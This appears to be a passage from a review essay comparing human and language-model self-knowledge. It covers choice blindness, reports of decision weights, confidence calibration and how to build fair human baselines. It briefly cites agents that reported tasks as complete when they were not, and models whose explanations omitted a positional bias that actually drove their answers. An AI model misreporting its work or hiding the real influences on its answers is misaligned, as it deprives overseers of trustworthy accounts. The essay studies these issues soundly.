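The stocking experiment has a similar problem. People may have inspected the pairs from left to right and, finding no real difference, favoured the last one they saw. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that position would then have affected the choice only indirectly, through the order of inspection. A shopper who thought "this pair seems the best" may have reported her thinking correctly, although she didn't know why it seemed so.

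In *Verbal reports as data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon objected to when Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were questioned as well as what they were asked. They argued that people can accurately report information they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36, for example, can report each intermediate result. If the experimenter waits and then asks why she did something, she may have forgotten much of this and will fill the gaps with a theory. If this is right, Nisbett and Wilson's evidence shows the limits of asking "why?" afterwards rather than of self-report in general.

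These objections weaken the claim that people have almost no access to their reasoning. But the critics also concede that people can't report influences they never attended to. Those may be the influences an outsider most needs to know about, such as an employer's bias against certain applicants.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they receive something they did not choose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

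Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. The rate was no higher than 26% even when the researchers included people who later said they had suspected something. After most swaps, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness, and found that these explanations were about as certain, detailed and emotional as those for real choices.

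Someone who says she chose a face for its earrings, when the face she chose had none, is wrong about what influenced her. But this doesn't show that her explanations of her real choices were wrong. She may have had a reason for her choice, forgotten it within seconds and found a new one in the photograph she was holding. The experimenters had no independent measure of what influenced the real choices, so they could not check people's explanations of them. The choices also had no consequences, and people might pay more attention when renting a flat. The experiment does show that a fluent, detailed explanation is poor evidence that a person knows why she chose something.

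An experimenter could play the same trick on a language model by editing the conversation to show a different choice. The model would be even less likely to notice than a person, because the edited text would be its only record of its choice. It could suspect a swap only if the recorded choice looked like one it would not make.

Models' explanations can also omit a real influence on their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Like the shoppers, the models were influenced by an option's position but gave other reasons for their choice.

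### Reporting what mattered in a choice

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can know a good deal about what influenced their choices. Their five studies, with 1,144 people in the final samples, examined choices between options that differed in several ways. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby, or a film's plot and dialogue. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used to decide.

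The researchers then fitted six decision models to each person's choices. In the classical model, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by each option's score on that attribute, and picks the option with the higher total. The other five models used one or more of three shortcuts. A person might consider only one attribute, weight all attributes equally, or note which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much.

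The table compares people's reports with the models that best fitted their choices. Each correlation is the average, across people, of the correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Correlation for weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
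| Reported the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute. They could get a correlation of 1 just by naming that attribute, but the third row shows that the result does not depend on them. People were less accurate at reporting how they combined the attributes, though they still named the best-fitting method two to three times as often as the 17% expected by chance.

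Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Their average prediction for the method was 36%, almost exactly right. The scientists therefore underestimated how well people knew what mattered to them, but not how well they knew the way they decided.

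Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves as more introspective were not reliably more accurate, so people's feeling that they understand their choices is a poor guide to whether they do.

### Scoring people against the wrong decision model

Studies in the 1970s and 1980s generally assumed that everyone used the classical model. Morris and colleagues found that it was the best fit for only 40% of people. If researchers fit the classical model to someone who used a shortcut, they may mark that person's accurate report as wrong.

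Suppose a woman cares equally about size, light and quiet, and takes whichever home is better on more of them. She has to choose between these two homes, scored from 0 to 1:

| | Size | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Home B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Home B is better on light and quiet, so the woman takes it. The classical model with equal weights gives A a total of 1.8 and B 1.2, so it predicts that she will take A. A leads by 0.8 on size, while B leads by only 0.2 on light and quiet combined, so the model predicts B only if size gets less than a quarter of the weight of each of the others. The researcher would conclude that she hardly cared about size and was wrong to report equal weights.

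Such errors partly cancel out over many varied choices, but any that remain make the fitted weights less accurate, which tends to lower their correlation with people's reports. Morris and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the best model for each person. They fitted the models to the choices alone, so allowing for shortcuts did not mean adjusting the weights to match people's reports. But a person may use a method that none of the models covers, or change methods partway through, so Morris and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as minimum estimates.

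### Observers who saw every choice

Participants might have inferred their weights by remembering their choices or by thinking about what people usually want in a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of a new group of observers all the choices made by one person from the earlier studies. The observers then estimated the weights and method that person had used. The researchers paid observers for accuracy but had not paid the original participants for it.

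The observers' average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Those people were also 24% to 35% more likely than the observers to report the right method. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people explain themselves no better than outsiders do, and the test was harder because these outsiders had seen the choices. But the observers also did fairly well, especially with homes, so a correlation of 0.63 is possible without privileged access.

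People may explain their own choices better than observers can because they know more about their own past, rather than because they observe the decision itself. A woman may remember that she was miserable in a small flat and conclude that size must have mattered to her. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers similar in age and background to the person they judged were no more accurate either, though a shared background does not give an observer that person's memories. A better test would change how people choose in a way they could not predict, for example with a subtle visual cue, and check whether they can report the change.

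The conditions probably favoured self-knowledge, because every attribute appeared in a labelled table and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. The guided questions about weights and methods did not cover influences outside the table, such as a tendency to pick the home on the right. People may therefore accurately report how much they cared about things they knowingly considered, but still miss the kind of influence that affected the stocking shoppers.

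### People and language models choosing homes

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) developed a shorter test in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. Participants chose among three homes 14 times. Each home was described by six attributes: commuting time, size, mortgage, school quality, attractiveness and lot size. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, once as a percentage of the decision and once as a rating from 1 to 9. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices.

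In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, which 239 people completed twice, the stated percentages had an average correlation of 0.54 with the estimated weights the first time and 0.53 a day or two later. Cash and Oppenheimer compared different people on one attribute at a time and averaged the results, whereas the 0.80 in Morris and colleagues' study compares different attributes within one person, so the figures are not directly comparable. Cash and Oppenheimer's correlations show whether people who say that commuting mattered a lot to them gave it more weight than others did. Knowing that most buyers care about the mortgage could raise a person's correlation in Morris and colleagues' study, but it would not raise the correlations in Cash and Oppenheimer's.

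Measurement error also lowers the correlation of 0.54. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the estimated weights would correlate at only about 0.75 between the two occasions even if people applied exactly the same preferences both times. The stated percentages correlated at 0.76 between occasions. By the formula for measurement error, even perfect self-knowledge would then produce a correlation of only about 0.75. This limit is rough, but it suggests that people knew their weights better than a correlation of 0.54 implies.

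*Worth the Weight* gave this kind of task to language models and a total of 436 people. In the first study, ChatGPT-4o's reported weights matched its choices significantly less well than people's matched theirs. In the second, the reports of three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people's.

The newer models may describe how they choose more accurately, but they may also choose more consistently. If a model applies the same priorities to every home, researchers can estimate the weight it gives each feature more precisely, so its reports will match those estimates better even if the reports are no more accurate.

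A home-choice task also doesn't rule out guessing from common human preferences. A language model could choose as a typical buyer would, then list a typical buyer's priorities when asked how much weight it gave each feature. Its report would match its choices even if it had no information about how it had made them. If its earlier choices were still in the conversation, it could infer those priorities from them, as Morris and colleagues' observers did.

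### Preferences assigned at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled out both explanations by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They set up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each one random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights.

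The researchers tested each model on new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, which matched the assigned weights well (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine being the character and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model could not see any of its choices, so it could not work out the weights from them.

| Reports compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
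|---|---|---|
| Random weights, model without preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after preference training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that general knowledge was almost useless for guessing the random weights, so the correlations of about 0.5 in the second row must come mostly from something the models learned in training. For the third row, the researchers trained the models to report some characters' weights correctly, then tested them on other characters. The improvement shows that the models had learned more than the answers in the training examples.

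The last two rows concern new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Models can again guess here, because a model can use the same idea of what he would like to choose his cereal and to describe his priorities. But practice at reporting random weights could not have taught the models what people usually prefer, so it may instead have improved their ability to turn preferences into numbers.

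Plunkett and colleagues point out that their trained models' correlations are close to the 0.80 that people achieved in Morris and colleagues' study. But only the models had practised with correct answers. The human figure is also an average of each person's correlation, while the models' figures pool 500 attributes across 100 characters.

The experiment also does not show how the models produced their reports. Learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may have taught a model the separate fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. It could then report this fact without any information about how it chooses, much as a person can recite a rule without watching herself follow it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that the models introspect.

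Using random preferences does not establish privileged access either, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same examples. GPT-4o-mini's reports might therefore predict GPT-4o's choices about as well as GPT-4o's own reports do.

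## Differences between people and models that limit the comparison

People and language models scored similarly in several of these experiments. After training, for example, GPT-4o's reports of its preferences matched its choices almost as closely as people's reports match theirs. The conclusions we can draw from such a match depend on the purpose of the comparison, because a difference between people and models can invalidate the comparison for one purpose but not for another.

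### Three uses of a comparison

The simplest use of the comparison is to score people and models against each other. For example, a hospital choosing between a doctor's "80% sure" and a model's can score both on the same cases to find out whose confidence better separates right diagnoses from wrong ones.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) adapts the feeling-of-knowing procedure from psychology. The model estimates how likely it is to solve a problem, then gives its confidence again after answering. A borrowed test works only if it puts the model in the situation that psychologists meant to create.

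The most ambitious use of the comparison is to infer a shared mechanism, for instance that models are overconfident for the same reasons as people. If so, remedies that work on people should also work on models.

If self-assessment is defined by its function, differences in mechanism arguably don't matter. A barometer and a meteorologist predict rain by different means, but we can still compare how often each is right. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn against dismissing an ability in a model because the model achieves it in an unfamiliar way. This argument holds for comparing scores, because the formulas don't depend on where the confidence came from.

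The comparison is weaker when the scores are applied to new conditions. Suppose a woman and a model both have a type 2 area of 0.75 on general-knowledge questions. Her confidence depends on how easily each answer came to mind, while the model's depends on how obscure the topic is. On a new test where every topic is equally obscure, her area might stay near 0.75 while the model's falls to 0.5.

Equal scores are also weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism. Children and language models can both pass tests of whether they understand that someone else holds a false belief, but models need several orders of magnitude more language than children to begin passing. Supporting a claim about mechanism requires evidence of what information a model's internal activity carries and whether changing that information changes the model's behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues rate both kinds of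 evidence as sparse for self-knowledge.

### Which self a model is judging

A student who predicts what she will remember is the same person who later takes the test. Researchers who study human self-assessment rely on this and don't need to check it. When a language model assesses itself, "itself" could mean the weights, a dated version, a persona or a single run. A persona can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, so confidence ratings from one persona may not apply to another.

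The same weights can also produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts. Before it starts an attempt, its ideal confidence rating is 70%. After it answers, the ideal rating is high if the answer is right and low if it is wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore trains the model's rating before reasoning on its results across a group of attempts, and its rating afterwards on the result of the individual attempt.

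A researcher who scores a model's advance forecasts against a single run of each problem may underrate the model. If it had a 70% chance of solving every problem and forecast 70% each time, its area under the type 2 ROC curve would be 0.5, even though its forecasts were perfect. Luck limits people's scores too, but an experimenter can easily have a model attempt the same problem afresh ten times, which is rarely possible with a person.

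Even within one conversation, the layout affects which text a model treats as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. Depending on how the researchers asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's reply than when it was in the user's message. People also judge their own arguments leniently, but the models gave higher ratings even to answers they would not have chosen, since the researchers had put every option in turn into the reply.

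The self being assessed may also include more than the model. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that calls the model, runs its tools and stores its notes. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. A harness that checked the result after every step could catch these false reports. The agent would then judge its work more accurately, although the model had not improved.

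Researchers can legitimately score the whole system, since people use notebooks and calculators too. But a company that puts the same model in a different harness can't assume the score will carry over. Uncertainty about what counts as the model's self therefore makes even a simple comparison of scores less reliable, unless the researcher specifies the version, instructions and tools.

### Time and effort as cues

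People judge their answers partly by how easily they came to mind. Steyvers and Peters note that people also use response time to judge how confident others are. These cues are useful because hard questions usually take people longer, and people notice the delay.

A language model that answers without step-by-step reasoning does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it takes no longer to produce "Canberra" when it is guessing than when it is almost certain. Some human tests cannot be used directly on models. The font-size illusion, for example, needs words that look large or small, but a model that receives plain text gets the same tokens in either case.

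Reasoning models write more for some problems than for others, so the length of their reasoning could in principle replace response time, but only if a model can detect that length. Liu and colleagues cite research in which DeepSeek-R1 could not tell how long its own reasoning was. Yet smaller models trained on its output had reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they were. A model's activity can apparently contain such information without the model reporting it.

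The length of a model's reasoning is also an unreliable sign of difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which researchers used a probe, a small program trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. The probe was over 90% confident in option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then went through all four options three times without changing the probe's confidence. The length of this reasoning would have made the question seem hard. In a second example, about the Python programming language, the probe's confidence changed along with the written reasoning, so longer reasoning can reflect real work. Two examples can't show how often each happens.

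Growing certainty does not necessarily help a model detect its errors. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that a Qwen3 model assigned to its eventual answer as it reasoned about mathematical problems with images. The probability rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

Models, like people, can misjudge in advance how much work a task will take. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports that some models abandon problems they could solve because they overestimate how many tokens the solution will need. Students in the planning-fallacy experiments made the opposite error and expected to finish sooner than they did. This difference is evidence against a shared mechanism.

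Models may have their own cues for judging confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to confidence. For each model, the directions found with five sets of problems had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. A model might use such a signal as a person uses ease of recall. But the researchers derived it from the models' stated confidence, so it may partly reflect how the models talk about confidence.

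Scores can still be compared when people and models rely on different cues, but manipulating a cue that people use may change nothing for a model. A null result would then provide little evidence about whether the model monitors itself.

### When a prediction becomes an attempt

Hart's feeling-of-knowing procedure removes the questions a person can already answer, so the person judges only questions they can't answer. A reasoning model can break this condition by solving the problem while it is supposed to be predicting, as some models did in Moran and Whiting's study. The prompt in *Beyond Calibration* includes the instruction "Do not solve it at all", but a model may still solve the problem in reasoning that the researcher cannot see. Barkan and colleagues used a stronger safeguard by switching the reasoning off.

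Even with its reasoning switched off, a model may already have the answer when it judges whether it can solve a problem. In the first DeepSeek-R1 example, the probe could decode the answer before the reasoning began. People have a similar problem with easy questions, since few adults can consider whether they know 7 × 8 without thinking of 56. Problems that take many steps are a better test for both people and models.

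If a model solves the problem before giving its rating, researchers can fairly compare that rating with the ratings people give after answering, but they can't conclude that the model could have predicted beforehand whether it would succeed.

Confidence before and after reasoning can differ greatly in quality. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mix of math problems. One version learned from a stronger model's correct solutions. Another was rewarded whenever its final answer was right. The third wrote its own solutions and learned from the stronger model's guidance on every token.

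The researchers then had each version solve new problems many times. The table shows how well confidence before reasoning predicted whether the most common answer would be right. It also shows accuracy when all solutions counted as votes and when only the most confident tenth did.

| Version | Type 2 area before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
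| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Learned from correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Guided on every token | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the rewarded version tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. After reasoning, it was the only version whose confidence clearly helped identify right answers. A good score for confidence in finished answers is therefore not evidence that a model can predict whether it will succeed.

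Li and colleagues measured confidence by how far the model concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens, which may explain the low score before reasoning. Before reasoning, the next token is the first word of the solution, and a model can concentrate its probability on a few first words even when it can't solve the problem.

### Feedback and memory

People learn from childhood how their efforts turn out. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people judge how likely they are to be right partly from how similar tasks turned out before. To judge this way, a person must find out her results and remember them.

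Unlike a person, a deployed model often has no record of how its past answers turned out. Its weights usually stay fixed, and unless its developers have added a memory, it starts each conversation without any record of earlier ones. Its developers may have graded many of its answers during training, which could make it more or less confident about certain topics, but it cannot look up those grades. Within a conversation it can learn from only a few cases, and some models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment barely adjusted their estimates.

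Comparing a person with a model that has no record of its past results is like comparing a student who has had hundreds of tests back with one who has had none. The scores correctly describe how well each assesses itself now, but the model's poor score doesn't show that it couldn't use such a record if it had one.

Zhang and colleagues gave models such a record without changing the models' weights. After each task, their system stores the task, the model's comments on its own work, its stated confidence, the result and a short lesson. For a new task, the system finds the 50 stored cases most similar in content and stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It also shows retrieved cases to the model, which looks for a recurring mistake and restates its confidence. The final estimate is the average of the success rate and the restated confidence. For example, if a model's initial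 confidence is 90%, 30 of the 50 similar cases succeeded, and the model lowers its confidence to 70%, the final estimate is 65%.

The researchers tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine benchmarks ranging from multiple-choice questions to long tasks with tools. They compared the system's estimates with the usual method, which measures agreement among ten answers to the same question. The system discriminated at least as well in 23 of 24 comparisons, and its calibration error was much lower.

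Persistent memory therefore weakens this difference between people and models. The system improves on people in one respect, because it consults its record every time, while people often neglect their past results when predicting how long a task will take.

However, half of the final estimate comes from a calculation outside the model. Another model's record usually worked nearly as well, and failed mainly where the two models made different errors. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning which tasks are hard for models in general, which an outsider could also learn.

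### Self-descriptions learned from other people

A child learns the words "I'm not sure" from others, but she also learns to use them when she is unsure. Her report is informative because it varies with how sure she is. A model can learn the words from its training text without learning to use them when it is unsure. Newer models may also learn from text about older ones, so a model that describes itself as bad at arithmetic may be repeating what people wrote about a predecessor.

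Once the outward signs of a mental property are common in the training text, a model can reproduce them whether or not it has the property. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the gaming problem, a term they take from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. They also discuss the view that a model plays characters, in which case the same model could play one character who claims to be conscious and another who denies it.

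Steyvers and Peters report that models translate words such as "likely" into probabilities that match people's usual understanding reasonably well. But a model that translates "likely" as about 70%, as most people do, can still use the word for answers that are right only half the time.

Models' ratings may also follow a convention of using round numbers. Liu and colleagues cite a study of models, including GPT-5.2, in which more than three-quarters of the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. Metacognitive efficiency was higher with a scale from 0 to 20. People also favour round numbers, and models may have learned this convention from human writing.

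Similarities between people and models are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when models could have copied them from human writing. For example, models may be overconfident partly because they learned to write from overconfident people. To rule out copying, researchers need facts about a model that its training text could not supply, such as the random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues gave to GPT-4o. Copying doesn't matter when comparing scores, because a learned phrase such as "I'm sure" improves discrimination only if the model uses it more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

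### Self-flattery and rewards in training

People often overrate themselves on qualities they value. One common explanation is that they want to look good to themselves or to others. Models may have no such motive, but training can reward similar behaviour.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, so abstaining would be better. Students guess for the same reason in exams that don't penalize wrong answers, and people don't take this as a sign that students overrate themselves. Steyvers and Peters suggest that training on human preferences also influences models, because people tend to prefer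 answers that don't express uncertainty.

OpenAI found that GPT-4's answer probabilities were less well calibrated after post-training, an early sign that this training can harm calibration. Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on the multiple-choice test MMLU, taking confidence from the probabilities of all four options. The table gives averages across the six models.

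| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

After post-training, all six models were more accurate but less well calibrated. The post-trained versions were also worse calibrated when the researchers explicitly asked for confidence in three different ways. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on most of the leading commercial models, because their makers don't release the base versions.

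Poor calibration can have causes other than post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated on mathematical problems when they answered immediately but became underconfident when they reasoned first, a pattern that self-flattery would not explain.

Post-training may also affect discrimination less than calibration. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison of base and post-trained Llama 3 models in which meta-d′ and d′ were nearly identical, and the M-ratio was only slightly lower after post-training. A model's overconfidence may therefore be better evidence of how its developers rewarded it than of how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

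Different rewards can have the opposite effect. Park and colleagues gave small open models one point for a right answer and another for correctly saying whether they knew it. They rewarded right answers because a model could otherwise earn full marks by answering wrongly on purpose and saying it didn't know. Training raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 36% to 51% and its discrimination score from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT 5.2's 0.94. Because training changed both how well the model answered and how well it assessed itself, a self-assessment from before the training would no longer have described it.

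## What makes a human baseline fair

A human score is a fair baseline for a model only if people and the model took the same test, with the same questions, wording, response scale, background information and marking criterion. Huff and Ulakci's study did not meet the last condition, because the people predicted their own memory while the models predicted someone else's. A fair baseline also has to allow for differences in accuracy, and researchers have to say which people it describes.

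### The same questions, scale and information

Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's answers and can also shift its confidence. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes a false-belief test on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object in the story was on a box instead of in it. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that named the options lowered a model's average confidence by about 3 points, enough to change the result of a close calibration comparison. Researchers should therefore try several equivalent wordings.

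People and models may also use a response scale differently, so a person's 4 out of 5 may not mean the same as a model's 4. Lin argues that researchers can't directly compare average scores until they have checked for this. Percentages make calibration easier to compare, because researchers can check whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Measures of discrimination are less sensitive to differences in how the scale is used.

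It is harder to give humans and models the same information. Servajean and Servajean gave their models each sentence in a new conversation, and they note that presenting many sentences at once might change the models' answers and confidence. A human participant, however, always remembers something from the earlier trials.

The test questions may also have appeared in the model's training text. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to 50 of 100 questions and gives each with 99% confidence. It answers 30 of the other 50 correctly and gives 80% confidence every time. Its type 2 area is 0.81 over the whole test but 0.5, or chance, on the questions it had not memorised. Lin advises researchers to rewrite published questions and compare results on equivalent versions. A model that does much better on one version may be recalling a memorised answer.

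### When the model is right far more often

If a model gets 95% of the questions right and people get 60%, a researcher can't compare them on the same questions and also match their accuracy. In this example, the model and one person each answer 100 questions and rate their confidence in each answer as high or low.

| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 80 | 50 |
| Right, low confidence | 15 | 10 |
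| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 3 | 24 |
| Type 2 area | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Area if one more error had high confidence | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The areas are equal, but the model's depends on only five errors. Changing the model's rating of one error moves its area by 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for the person. The model would need about 800 questions to make as many errors as the person made in 100.

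The type 2 area cannot be calculated for someone who makes no errors. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on learning with AI assistants, ended with a six-question test. In one group, the researchers excluded 64 of 144 people from the type 2 analysis because they got everything right or everything wrong. The group's average area of 0.75 describes only the other 80, so it is a poor baseline for a model that rarely makes a mistake.

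High accuracy also makes it easier to be well calibrated. If the model says "90%" after every answer, its calibration error is only 0.05, even though its ratings don't help identify the wrong answers. Suppose the person says "90%" for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and "30%" for the other 50, of which 15 are right. She is perfectly calibrated and has a type 2 area of 0.81. The model still has the better Brier score (0.05 against her 0.15), because it knows more answers, not because it monitors itself better.

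On two-choice tasks, researchers can correct for accuracy with the M-ratio. Where that isn't possible, Servajean and Servajean advise caution in comparing groups whose accuracy differs. Researchers can also give the model harder questions, but they should choose them by topic or difficulty before testing. Keeping only the questions the model got wrong would fill the test with its misconceptions and make it look overconfident, much as trick questions did with people.

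A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at judging its own answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared four small open models and found that the amount of information in their confidence differed by a factor of about two and did not rise with accuracy. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but hardly changed this amount in three of the four. A researcher might therefore use temperature to bring a model's accuracy closer to people's on the same questions, though a 35-point gap may be too large to close this way.

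### One model sampled a hundred times

A researcher who tests a hundred people can use the variation among them to estimate how other people like them would do. Repeating the test a hundred times with one model shows only how much that model's results vary from run to run. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating runs as participants inflates the effective sample size and makes the results look too precise.

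Repeated runs help estimate how often a model gets a given question right, but they don't add questions. If a model misses the same five questions in each of 100 runs, the researcher has 500 wrong answers but only five questions for testing whether the model's confidence drops when it is wrong. A sounder analysis averages the runs for each question and treats the questions as the sample.

Conclusions about models in general require testing many models, and even those are not independent in the way people are. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on the task of listing words that begin with a given letter. Even groups that mixed different models varied less than people did, partly because models from different companies used largely the same words.

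### The typical person, the best person and the group

How researchers combine people's scores can change the baseline. Suppose two people answer the same number of questions and both say "70%" after every answer.

| | Stated confidence | Actual success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate person | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| More accurate person | 70% | 90% | 0.20 |
| Pooled answers | 70% | 70% | 0 |

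The pooled answers are perfectly calibrated, although neither person is. Pooling had a similar effect when Cash and colleagues had people predict football results. ChatGPT's estimates of its own score were less accurate than people's average estimate but more accurate than the typical person's.

Averaging works when people make different errors. If everyone shares an error of 3 points and also has a personal error of about 20, the average of 100 people will typically miss by about 4. If a model's runs share an error of 18 points and differ from one another by only 3, the average of 100 runs will still miss by 18. Lin cites research in which models failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds" because their errors were not independent.

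The best person is a more demanding baseline, but part of her score may be luck. If 100 people all have a true type 2 area of 0.70, and chance spreads their measured areas with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of them will score about 0.95. To avoid this, researchers can choose the best person on one set of questions and score her on another.

The right baseline depends on the decision it will inform. A hospital that might replace one doctor's opinion with a model's needs to know how well a typical doctor does, while one that already averages several doctors' opinions needs to know how well that average does. Neither hospital would learn much from the scores of students or online workers, who may know less medicine and have had less feedback on their diagnoses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, therefore asks developers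 to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

People also need a reason to try. *ChatBench* (2025) ran pilot studies on online workers, with and without a bonus for correct answers. On mathematics questions, accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. The researchers worried that the bonus would tempt people to look up answers, but saw no evidence that it did.

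A bonus for right answers gives people no reason to be honest about their confidence. Researchers can instead deduct money in proportion to the Brier score. Someone who thinks she has a 70% chance of being right then expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says "70%", 0.25 if she says "50%" and 0.30 if she says "100%", so she expects to lose the least by reporting her true confidence. Researchers can describe the same rule to a model, but the model has no money at stake.

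### Two coaches and five models

*Generative AI as a metacognitive agent* (Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models outperformed people on every measure of metacognition. The human baseline was two people who had recently passed the International Coaching Federation's exam. The coaches and five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, answered 20 questions that imitated the exam. For each question, they chose the best and worst ways for a coach to respond to a client, and rated their confidence in both choices.

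The coaches and the models chose the best response every time, so the study could not test whether they were less confident when wrong. It measured discrimination as the share of right answers given with high confidence minus the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. With no wrong answers, the score is only the share of answers given with high confidence. The coaches scored 1.00 and the models 0.98, so the models did not outperform people even on this measure.

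The choices of the worst response did include errors:

| | Right | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches | 30% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Models, average | 40% | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The published example has four possible responses. Someone who identifies the best one and guesses among the other three will find the worst 33% of the time, so both groups were close to chance. One expert wrote the questions with GPT-4, which later took the test, and then set the answer key. Two newly qualified coaches disagreed with the key on most questions, so the key may be unreliable. Someone who is always certain and right 30% of the time is overconfident by 0.70. The coaches' overconfidence is higher than that, which is inconsistent with the other figures unless the researchers rounded the 30% heavily.

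Of the five models, three were overconfident by 0.37 to 0.64, and two were underconfident by 0.20 and 0.23. These errors partly cancel in the average, so it looks better calibrated than four of the five models were. Saying "50%" every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than either group's.

Pavlović and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistical tests or general conclusions. Two coaches were almost certain of answers that one expert rejected, and five models from early 2024 differed widely in confidence. These results don't show whether people or models are better at recognising their own errors.

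### People and GPT-4 across three question formats

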